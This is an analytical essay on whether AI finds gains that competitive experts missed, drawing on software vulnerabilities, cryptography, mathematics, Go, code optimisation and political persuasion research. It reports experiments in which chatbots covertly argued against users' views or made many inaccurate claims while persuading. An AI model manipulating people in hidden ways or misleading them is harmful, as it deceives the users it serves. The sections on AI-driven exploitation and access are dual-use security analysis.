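The profit motive does much less to correct software flaws than to correct share prices. Traders who profit from a price gap help to close it, whereas an attacker who profits from a software flaw tries to keep it from being fixed. A researcher who reports the flaw usually earns a modest reward that bears little relation to the damage it could have done.

Scarce experts also used to need weeks to search a large program for flaws, and they often found nothing. Epoch AI notes that Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, estimated that AI models did the equivalent of a year of its simulated break-ins in under three weeks. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, an older paper, explains that a defender has to work much harder than a dedicated attacker to prevent a single break-in, because the attacker needs only one flaw. It also cites an argument that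 testing a large system soon brings diminishing returns once the obvious mistakes are gone.

The companies that could have paid to find more flaws didn't bear all the losses from the ones they missed. When a flaw in a company's software exposes hospital records, much of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients. A company that counts only its own losses will stop searching long before the search stops being worthwhile for everyone affected. Organisations that buy software also put off replacing it. *Cyber chief*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed to AI that can uncover longstanding weaknesses.

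People rarely reread old code that seems to work, particularly when volunteers maintain it. Mythos Preview found subtle bugs that had remained for years in heavily tested software.

A flaw can survive even after someone has noticed it, as one did in PHP, a programming language that runs a large part of the world's websites. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports the history given by the PHP Foundation, the charity that supports the language. In 2024 the first outside security audit in several years found signs of a problem. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair, because the options risked breaking existing websites or required changes from many outside programmers at once. Few people understood that part of the code well enough to fix it, and they had other work. Nobody yet knew of a way to use the flaw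 to take over a server, and work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

In August 2026 an outside review by AI companies drew serious attention to this flaw and a second one. The review mainly gave a reason to treat the older flaw as urgent, rather than uncovering a new mistake.

### Disclosure without repair

The PHP team planned to announce the flaws and release the fixes together, but the details leaked, and it released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026. Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days earlier, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Researchers at the security company Wiz put the share of the internet affected at 70 percent (quoted in Alspach, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, 2026).

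A published fix protects a server only after someone installs it. InfoQ describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had arrived. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Publishing a fix also helps attackers by showing them where the flaw was. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity against PHP servers began shortly after the fixes came out. Many servers were running outdated versions, and disclosure made things worse for their owners. Four weeks later PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, including one that an October repair had only partly fixed.

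There were many attempted attacks, but few confirmed break-ins became public, considering how much of the web was exposed. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) describes what is probably the most serious one, in which hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network with ties to the American government. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. But there may have been few known break-ins because the reaction worked, and spies who succeeded would not have made it public.

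Project Glasswing ran into the same problem on a larger scale. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. More fixes were on the way, because the usual 90 days before publication had not run out. But a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies repairing their own code were faster and fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available model.

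So far, AI has sped up finding flaws more than repairing them. Until repairs catch up, anyone who stole a list of confirmed but unfixed flaws could gain an advantage from them without having to find them first.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics

A flaw in a program affects the computers that run it. Cryptography, which keeps messages and payments secret and proves who sent them, depends on mathematical problems that experts believe are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. A much faster way to solve one of these problems would weaken every system that relies on its difficulty.

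The skill that has let AI settle open questions in pure mathematics is useful here too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described improved attacks, found with Mythos Preview, on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a simplified version of a very widely used cipher. The attacks did not affect systems in use.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and its rival OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found more serious weaknesses, in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government but did not publish their methods or name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

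British officials had already confirmed part of this. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms in current use. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and thought it would remain a matter for national security agencies.

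Cryptographers trust an algorithm because many able people have tried and failed to break it. In this case, that argument from efficiency led people to trust algorithms that had undiscovered weaknesses. Outsiders cannot judge how large the advantage was because they don't know which algorithms are affected or how much computing an attack would take. An intelligence agency may also have found the same weaknesses earlier and said nothing.

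Either company would have been unwise to count on keeping such a secret for long. The two were evidently looking in similar places at about the same time, though the statement doesn't say they found the same weaknesses. It also notes that other countries have research labs.

Replacing cryptography, however, takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the American government has moved its deadline from 2035 to 2030 and that some equipment cannot be updated at all. In Britain, about 70 percent of internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. Someone with a practical way to exploit the weaknesses could keep attacking systems that had not yet switched. Switching also does not protect messages that an eavesdropper has already copied.

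In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world was already replacing its old algorithms and could test the new ones before relying on them. His reasoning fails if AI also undermines the mathematical problems behind the new algorithms. In the same week as the joint statement, Anthropic published separate research that left it "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind two of the new standards, although the research did not break either in practice.

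### What access can buy

Price impact limits a forecasting edge in the stock market, but not a good exploit. Copying an exploit costs almost nothing, and the thousandth break-in costs no more than the first, though each one adds to the risk that somebody notices.

The argument that access leads to power starts with what computers control. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Anyone who could shut such services down at will could make demands of a government. An intruder might also steal a rival's designs, learn a government's plans before a negotiation, or take over computers to run more copies of an AI, and none of these gains depends on finding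 a willing seller.

The case against is that access to a system does not give an intruder its owner's authority, and the access usually ends once the owner discovers it. An intruder in a central bank's computers might read its forecasts but could not set monetary policy for long. Owners can disconnect their machines, as hundreds did in October, and then restore them from copies. Stolen money can also be hard to keep. One Glasswing partner, a bank, used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal got into a customer's email.

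Strong defences may also stop a capable attacker from getting in. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the UK's AI Security Institute could not tell from its tests whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The model later completed both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, although it succeeded at one of them in only three of ten attempts.

Recent attacks suggest that most attackers were not held back by a shortage of secret flaws. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the NCSC's finding that attacks by AI agents had used common tools and no new weaknesses. However, attackers could now work fast, cheaply and without a break. This makes AI more dangerous to ordinary organisations, which leave known flaws unrepaired. It also implies that a private collection of new flaws gives an attacker less of an advantage than it seems to, except against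 the careful targets that matter most in a contest between states.

How long access lasts depends on how its holder uses it. A spy who only reads may go unnoticed for years, but gains only information. Sabotage puts pressure on the victim at once, but the victim starts repairing the damage the same day. To turn sabotage into a decisive advantage, an attacker would have to disable every rival's means of striking back, including weapons that may not be connected to any network, before any of them could respond. So far there is evidence of theft, spying and disruption, but none of an attacker gaining lasting control over a state that resisted. Using stolen knowledge or computing power to build a lead in another technology seems more plausible, although it would take longer and give the victim more time to notice.

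Finding flaws faster weakens one part of this reassurance. An attacker is very unlikely to keep ten flaws private for a year if others have a 50 percent chance of finding each one in that time. But an attacker who could find all ten in a morning would need to keep them private for only a day, and would have about a 98 percent chance of doing so. The attacker would then have to get through ten sets of defences and finish before the owners disconnected their machines.

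## Open problems in mathematics, the game of Go and tuned computer code

Many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found had survived because few people had time to look for them. The argument from efficiency should be stronger in fields where able people have already searched hard. Go players had competed for centuries, mathematicians had worked on their most famous problems for decades, and Google had paid engineers for years to speed up the code in its data centres. AI has since searched all three fields again, and the amount it found varied widely.

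### Go professionals were far from perfect play

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more territory than the opponent. People have played it in East Asia for more than 2,500 years, and professionals start training as children. If competition could find every improvement in a field, the best professionals should have been playing almost perfectly.

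In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, was given the rules but no human games, and it trained by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A professional playing two games a day would need about 6,700 years to play that many. After this training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none.

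In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. The moves became significantly better once such programs existed. Part of the improvement may have come from new ideas that players developed themselves, apparently prompted by the programs' moves. The measure probably overstates the improvement a little, because players who train with a program will tend to choose moves that a similar program rates highly. Still, the improvement suggests that professionals had not been near the limit of good play, where they would have had little left to learn.

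Competition had made Go professionals very hard for one another to beat. But each only had to be slightly better than the next, and none had ever met a much stronger opponent, so they couldn't tell how far they were from perfect play. Fierce competition among experts in any field shows that other people will struggle to beat them, but it shows very little about how much better it is possible to be.

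Superhuman Go programs have weaknesses too. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a free program that plays far above human level. These programs didn't play Go well, but they won more than 97 percent of their games by luring KataGo into serious blunders. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help. KataGo remained vulnerable even after further training against the attack. So a searcher far ahead of everyone in a field can still have weaknesses that much weaker rivals can find. KataGo isn't efficient relative to someone who knows the attack, even if that person would lose any normal game.

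### Famous problems in mathematics

In mathematics, a run of AI results in 2026 settled problems that had defeated people for between 40 and 170 years.

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + *ε*) pairs, where *ε* is a fixed number above zero. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a shorter, human-checked version of the proof and report that the model produced the mathematics in one go. The model built the point sets from number fields,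 which algebraists have studied since the nineteenth century, so the ingredients had long been available.

**The Jacobian conjecture** dates from 1939. In three dimensions, it concerns rules that turn three numbers (*x*, *y*, *z*) into three others by adding and multiplying. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant is calculated from the rule's rates of change. If it is never zero, the rule never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture was that such a rule never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are.

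On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that came out of work with the company's model Claude Fable. It fitted into a social media post, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. The rule sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to these three numbers:

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

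2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who knows some calculus can check this by hand. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a computer-checked version dated the same day.

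Finding the rule was much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao counts 1,299 coefficients of the determinant that have to cancel, while the three polynomials have only 120 adjustable coefficients each, or 360 in total. Even if each adjustable coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3^360, or about 10^172, rules to try.

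With hindsight, the counterexample can be explained more simply. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A cubic with three different roots can be split into such a pair in three ways, because any of the roots can go to the linear factor, so three inputs share one output. But Tao shows that if the linear factor's root stays distinct from the other two, a small change to the input can't swap it with either of them, so nearby inputs have different outputs. The counterexample is a three-dimensional slice of this multiplication, written in different coordinates.

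This took 87 years even though mathematicians had not neglected the problem. Guccione, Guccione and Valqui (2014), in *On the shape of possible counterexamples to the Jacobian Conjecture*, worked out in detail what a counterexample in two dimensions would have to look like, and that case is still open. In three dimensions, a short counterexample existed, but the main obstacle seems to have been that there were far too many candidates to test without a good idea of where to look. Mathematicians who believed the conjecture also had less reason to look for a counterexample.

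**VP ≠ VNP** was hard in a different way. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. If the rows are (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a larger table, the permanent is the sum of all the products you can make by multiplying one number from each row, never using a column twice. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products. A 20 by 20 table has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products. A shortcut gets the determinant in a few thousand steps, but the best known method for the permanent of an *n* by *n* table takes around 2^*n* steps.

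In the late 1970s the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. His conjecture is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof, and OpenAI released another about four hours later, according to the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (Zhang, 2026). Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, for some constant *c*. This bound grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, but far more slowly than 2^*n*.

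Researchers had worked on the problem for decades, including in a large programme that approached it through geometry and algebra. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), notes that Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. It splits the problem into two cases and handles one of them by diagonalisation, the construction of something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls this "the oldest trick in the book". Yet Tom Gur of Cambridge, whom Zhang quotes, thinks the advance goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. Both can be right if the individual techniques were old and nobody had been able to combine them. The problem was hard, but much of the human effort had also gone into an approach that proved unnecessary.

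Three days earlier Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, again produced with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed this check the next day. By 25 November a team at Anthropic had cut the proof to about 76,000 lines.

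This problem wasn't neglected either. It carried a $1 million prize, and according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt by an unreleased version of Claude that still raised the share of the relevant cases known to obey the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. A full proof followed about three months after that partial result, on a problem human mathematicians had left unsolved for 167 years.

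### Problems that few people had tried

Erdős's other problems are a different kind of evidence. Some are famous, but many are remarks in old papers that hardly anyone followed up. Thomas Bloom's online list of them marks a problem as open if Bloom doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the problems, but the model had found solutions that mathematicians had already published, in a literature that nobody had searched thoroughly.

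Later systems did solve open problems. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent that solved nine by proposing proof strategies and checking each step in Lean. Tao has described the list as a core of very hard problems with a long tail of barely explored ones, and AI made its early progress in that tail.

Mathematicians rarely record the weeks they spent on a problem before giving up, so it is hard to say exactly how many of the solved problems had been open because few people had tried them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of which had needed only a single prompt, whereas Torres describes months of expert guidance behind the Riemann proof. A solution from a single prompt shows that the search now takes little work, but it is weak evidence of how hard people had searched before. The unit distance disproof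 also needed only one prompt, after 80 years of human effort.

The argument from efficiency holds fairly well for problems that stayed open because they were neglected. Solving an obscure problem brings almost no reward, so no one was missing a large gain. The famous problems are harder to reconcile with the argument, because solving one would have made a mathematician's career.

### A few percent at Google

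AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system keeps a population of programs, and a language model changes some of the better ones. An evaluator, which the user usually supplies, runs and scores each new version. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption code on Google's own chips, adds that only correct, high-ranking programs go back into the population.

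Google already had strong reasons to make its code efficient. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also made an important kernel, a small routine that the chips run repeatedly, 23 percent faster on average. The kernel multiplies matrices (tables of numbers) during the training of Google's Gemini models.

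Google DeepMind put the resulting saving in Gemini's training time at only 1 percent. If the kernel took up a share *f* of the training time, making it 23 percent faster saves

*f* × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.19*f*

so a saving of 1 percent implies that *f* was about 5 percent. A large improvement to one part of a big system usually shrinks in this way.

Progress on matrix multiplication itself has been just as slow. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that multiplies two 4 by 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found one with 48 that works for complex numbers. For very large matrices, theorists study how fast the number of steps grows with the number of rows, *n*. The schoolbook method needs about *n*³ steps. Between 2020 and 2024, three successive papers lowered the best known exponent from 2.37286 to 2.37134. With 10,000 rows, that would save about 1.4 percent of the steps, other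 things being equal. The methods behind these records are also far too cumbersome to use. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a further improvement, for which AlphaEvolve rewrote the program that searches for better bounds. Each trial took about five hours on one graphics chip.

Another near-perfect algorithm finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. In November 2026 three computer scientists published a version that runs in linear time, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Aaronson calls this "a huge open problem for decades", and the three wrote that AI had generated the main ideas. But the old algorithm was slower by a factor that stays below 5 for any network that could exist in practice.

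An efficient domain should leave small gains like these, because engineers find the big savings first, and each later one is smaller and takes longer to find. Across a wider set of 67 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in 8. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano thought that an expert in the right area might have found any one of these results in a few months; AlphaEvolve's advantage was that it could work on all 67 problems.

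If a company owns $100 billion of computing equipment, 0.7 percent of it is worth $700 million, enough to employ 1,400 engineers for a year at $500,000 each. A firm that could have paid that many people to look for this gain still missed it, so large gains can remain even in well-tuned code.

A 1 percent gain in effective computing power gives a company only a small lead, which a rival could cancel by buying 1 percent more machines. Doubling that power would take about 70 such gains in a row, and they normally get harder to find. The exception would be gains that speed up the search for further gains, which is why so much attention goes to AI that improves AI research.

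### Cheap trials and certain checks

AI did well in these three domains partly because each trial takes few resources and gives a quick, certain result. A game of Go ends with a winner, and a computer can time a program or check a proof.

Suppose a searcher produces 10,000 wrong ideas for every right one. If a computer can check each idea for a cent, finding the right one costs about $100, whereas an expert who needs a day for each would take about 27 years. The check also has to be reliable. One that wrongly accepts 1 percent of bad ideas would pass about 100 of them along with the good one, and someone would still have to identify the good one.

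The researchers who searched company accounts for stock predictors could also test ideas easily, but they could not be certain from share prices which of their finds were luck. In mathematics, a proof checker can verify whether a proof is valid, so a machine can make a very large number of attempts without filling the results with flukes.

Checking proofs is also taking less human work. In August 2026 Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was first proved in the 1990s. The agents took eleven days, and people wrote none of the mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the goal. Somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement means what it should. Before the Riemann proof appeared, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had included this in a published list of questions to ask about any such proof. Torres also cites a paper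 by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with one of OpenAI's results did not match the written argument.

### What a theorem can buy

Proving the Riemann hypothesis brought fame but no obvious power over anyone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains why the proof doesn't endanger online security, much of which relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors. A better estimate of how many primes there are does not help anyone find the particular two behind a key. Mathematicians had also been deriving results for generations by assuming the hypothesis was true, and anyone who could have used those results in practice could have made the same assumption.

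Other theorems rule possibilities out. VP ≠ VNP means that no fast general method for computing the permanent exists, which may save people from looking for one. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, another problem that AI solved in November, similarly limits the advantage that the owner of a quantum computer can expect. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* that an ordinary computer can efficiently imitate a certain class of quantum algorithms on most inputs.

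A lead in mathematics is also short. OpenAI announced its unit distance result on 20 May. The references in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) show that mathematicians were discussing the best possible exponent online the next day, and one had posted an answer by 23 May. Secrecy might not have helped for long, since two companies proved VP ≠ VNP within hours of each other. In August, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had a breakthrough on equations for the flow of fluids after almost a year's work. According to Willison, rumours then reached OpenAI, and the two learned that a team there was working on a related problem with a similar approach.

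The best reply is that the methods matter more than the theorems. Google DeepMind adapted the techniques behind its Go programs into AlphaTensor, which searched for faster ways to multiply matrices. AI's ability to solve open problems in pure mathematics has already helped it find weaknesses in cryptography. Some results also come with an algorithm. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with its size. Engineers turn many problems in chip design and scheduling into puzzles of this kind, so a faster method could be very valuable if it worked at realistic sizes. The record-breaking methods for multiplying matrices do not, and this one may not either.

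The most valuable discovery of this kind would be a practical proof that P equals NP, which would let its finder quickly solve an enormous range of problems, including breaking most of today's encryption. Few experts expect one. Aaronson lowered his probability that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent after the refutation and raised it to 96 percent after the VP ≠ VNP result. Fortnow thinks people and machines are still far from settling the question either way.

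The skill is more likely than any single theorem to carry over to other tasks, especially those where trials are also quick and results can be checked with certainty. Codebreaking is one of them, because a guessed key either decrypts the message or doesn't. A searcher loses much of this advantage when each trial takes a growing season or when the result depends on how someone else reacts.

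## Changing voters' minds

The value of a political argument depends on how voters react to it, so nobody can check it the way a computer checks a proof. Campaigns still have strong reasons to find out what works, because they are competing for control of governments. They spend heavily on every contest and have let researchers test many of their methods in randomised trials. If there were an easy way to win many votes, somebody should have found it.

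### Letters, phone calls and doorstep visits

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Forty were existing studies of letters, phone calls, advertisements and doorstep visits. Kalla and Broockman ran the other nine with a national canvassing organisation in 2015 and 2016. Most of the 49 compared voters a campaign had contacted with similar voters it had left alone or spoken to about something else.

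In general elections, campaign contact during the last two months changed almost nobody's choice of candidate. The existing studies found an average gain of 0.13 percentage points, or about one vote for every 800 people contacted, with a plausible range from −0.29 to 0.55. With the new studies included, the average for phone calls and visits was 0.58 points, which was still statistically indistinguishable from zero.

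Kalla and Broockman argue that by the last weeks of a campaign, voters have already heard everything about the candidates that they care to remember, and most vote by party label. Persuasion worked better when voters couldn't choose by party label. Campaign contact gained an average of 3.2 points in ballot measures, where voters decide on a policy directly, and about 4.5 points in primaries, where candidates of the same party compete, though the estimate for primaries is very imprecise.

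Early contact in general elections could also win support, but the effect faded. In one state legislative race, letters sent months before the election raised support by 3 points when researchers measured it immediately. That gain had disappeared closer to the election, and the same letters had no reliable effect when sent late.

The other exception involved candidates with unusually unpopular positions and campaigns that worked hard to find voters who would object to those positions. The canvassing organisation ran early experiments to learn which groups it could persuade, then concentrated on those. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report in *What Campaigns Need to Know* that this gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race. The evidence for this exception is weaker than the rest, and they accept that it could be a fluke.

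A better letter or doorstep script would probably persuade few more voters in an American general election. But campaigns kept paying for contact that persuaded almost nobody, so heavy spending is poor evidence that the spenders have found what works.

### What a conversation with AI can do

A language model can hold a separate conversation with every voter who is willing to have one, whereas a canvasser can talk to only one household at a time and a letter can't answer objections.

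Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how well AI models change people's political views in three experiments with British adults that produced 76,977 responses. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. People talked for nine minutes on average, although they would have been paid even if they had stopped after two exchanges.

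The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved average agreement by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Nature*, tested persuasion about candidates instead of issues. They recruited about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. Each participant talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Models arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while models arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada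 and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

Americans choosing a president were the hardest to move, as Kalla and Broockman's theory would predict. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear that a real campaign would get the same results.

Both teams concluded that the models persuaded mainly by supplying facts, or what looked like facts. In the British experiments, models told to focus on information moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals tailored to people's moral values did worse than the appeals from models told only to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

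Instructing models to use facts makes some more persuasive and others less. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. The instruction raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. On immigration, the models persuaded 20 percent of participants on average, while a human campaign video persuaded 13.5 percent. Older models had only matched such videos.

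### Bigger models or better training

The evidence suggests that owning the largest model would give a campaign only a modest advantage over others, because persuasiveness doesn't rise steeply with a model's size. Across all their models, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computing power in training added 1.6 points, and a hundred times as much added 3.2. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had given them different further training.

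The researchers also trained models to persuade. A second model predicted how much each of at least a dozen possible replies would change the listener's mind, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the open models but only about 0.6 to the commercial ones. A small open model went from about 6 points to 9, which made it as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A lead in persuasion would therefore be hard to keep, since a rival with little money could close most of the gap.

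More persuasive models were also less accurate. Of the 466,769 claims the researchers checked, 81 percent were accurate. But the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent when it was instructed to use information. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, but nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

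The false claims do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. A model probably makes more mistakes when it has to produce many claims quickly. A campaign that used such a model would give its opponents many errors to expose, although voters talking to the model might not notice them.

### Against champions and canvassers

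*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with competitive and professional persuaders. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and earned bonuses for doing well, but the AI still moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders did better than the AI's average.

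The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it no longer had a lead over debaters who had since practised against it. The AI seems to have won by supplying more material rather than by finding a way to persuade that skilled people had missed. In Go, by contrast, programs found moves that professionals had overlooked.

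AI can also get people to act. In another of these experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence on average, and talking to the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation with an AI model increased the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The models and instructions that changed opinions most differed from those that won the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had disagreed, while signatures came mainly from people who already agreed.

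A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to get its supporters to vote than by arguing with its opponents. Kalla and Broockman's canvassers raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly 2 points in 2016 but failed to change voters' minds there. None of these AI experiments recorded whether or how anyone voted.

Most of the change in opinion faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the debating and canvassing experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. A campaign needs its effect to last only until polling day, after which the winner holds office for years. It would do best to talk to voters late, but Kalla and Broockman found that ordinary contact is least effective then.

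### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

These experiments all paid people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and file uploads, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and paid American voters to use it regularly. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups.

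For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the question had been on a ballot, the hidden campaign would have shifted about 1 percent of votes and the open conversation 21 percent. The estimate for the hidden campaign is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

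One reason is that basic income seldom came up. Velez and colleagues chose it because it is relevant to everyday talk about work and money, and they added news stories and suggested questions to create more openings. Even so, 40 percent of the group never saw the chatbot mention it. Abortion came up in only 0.04 percent of conversations on the platform and immigration in 0.3 percent.

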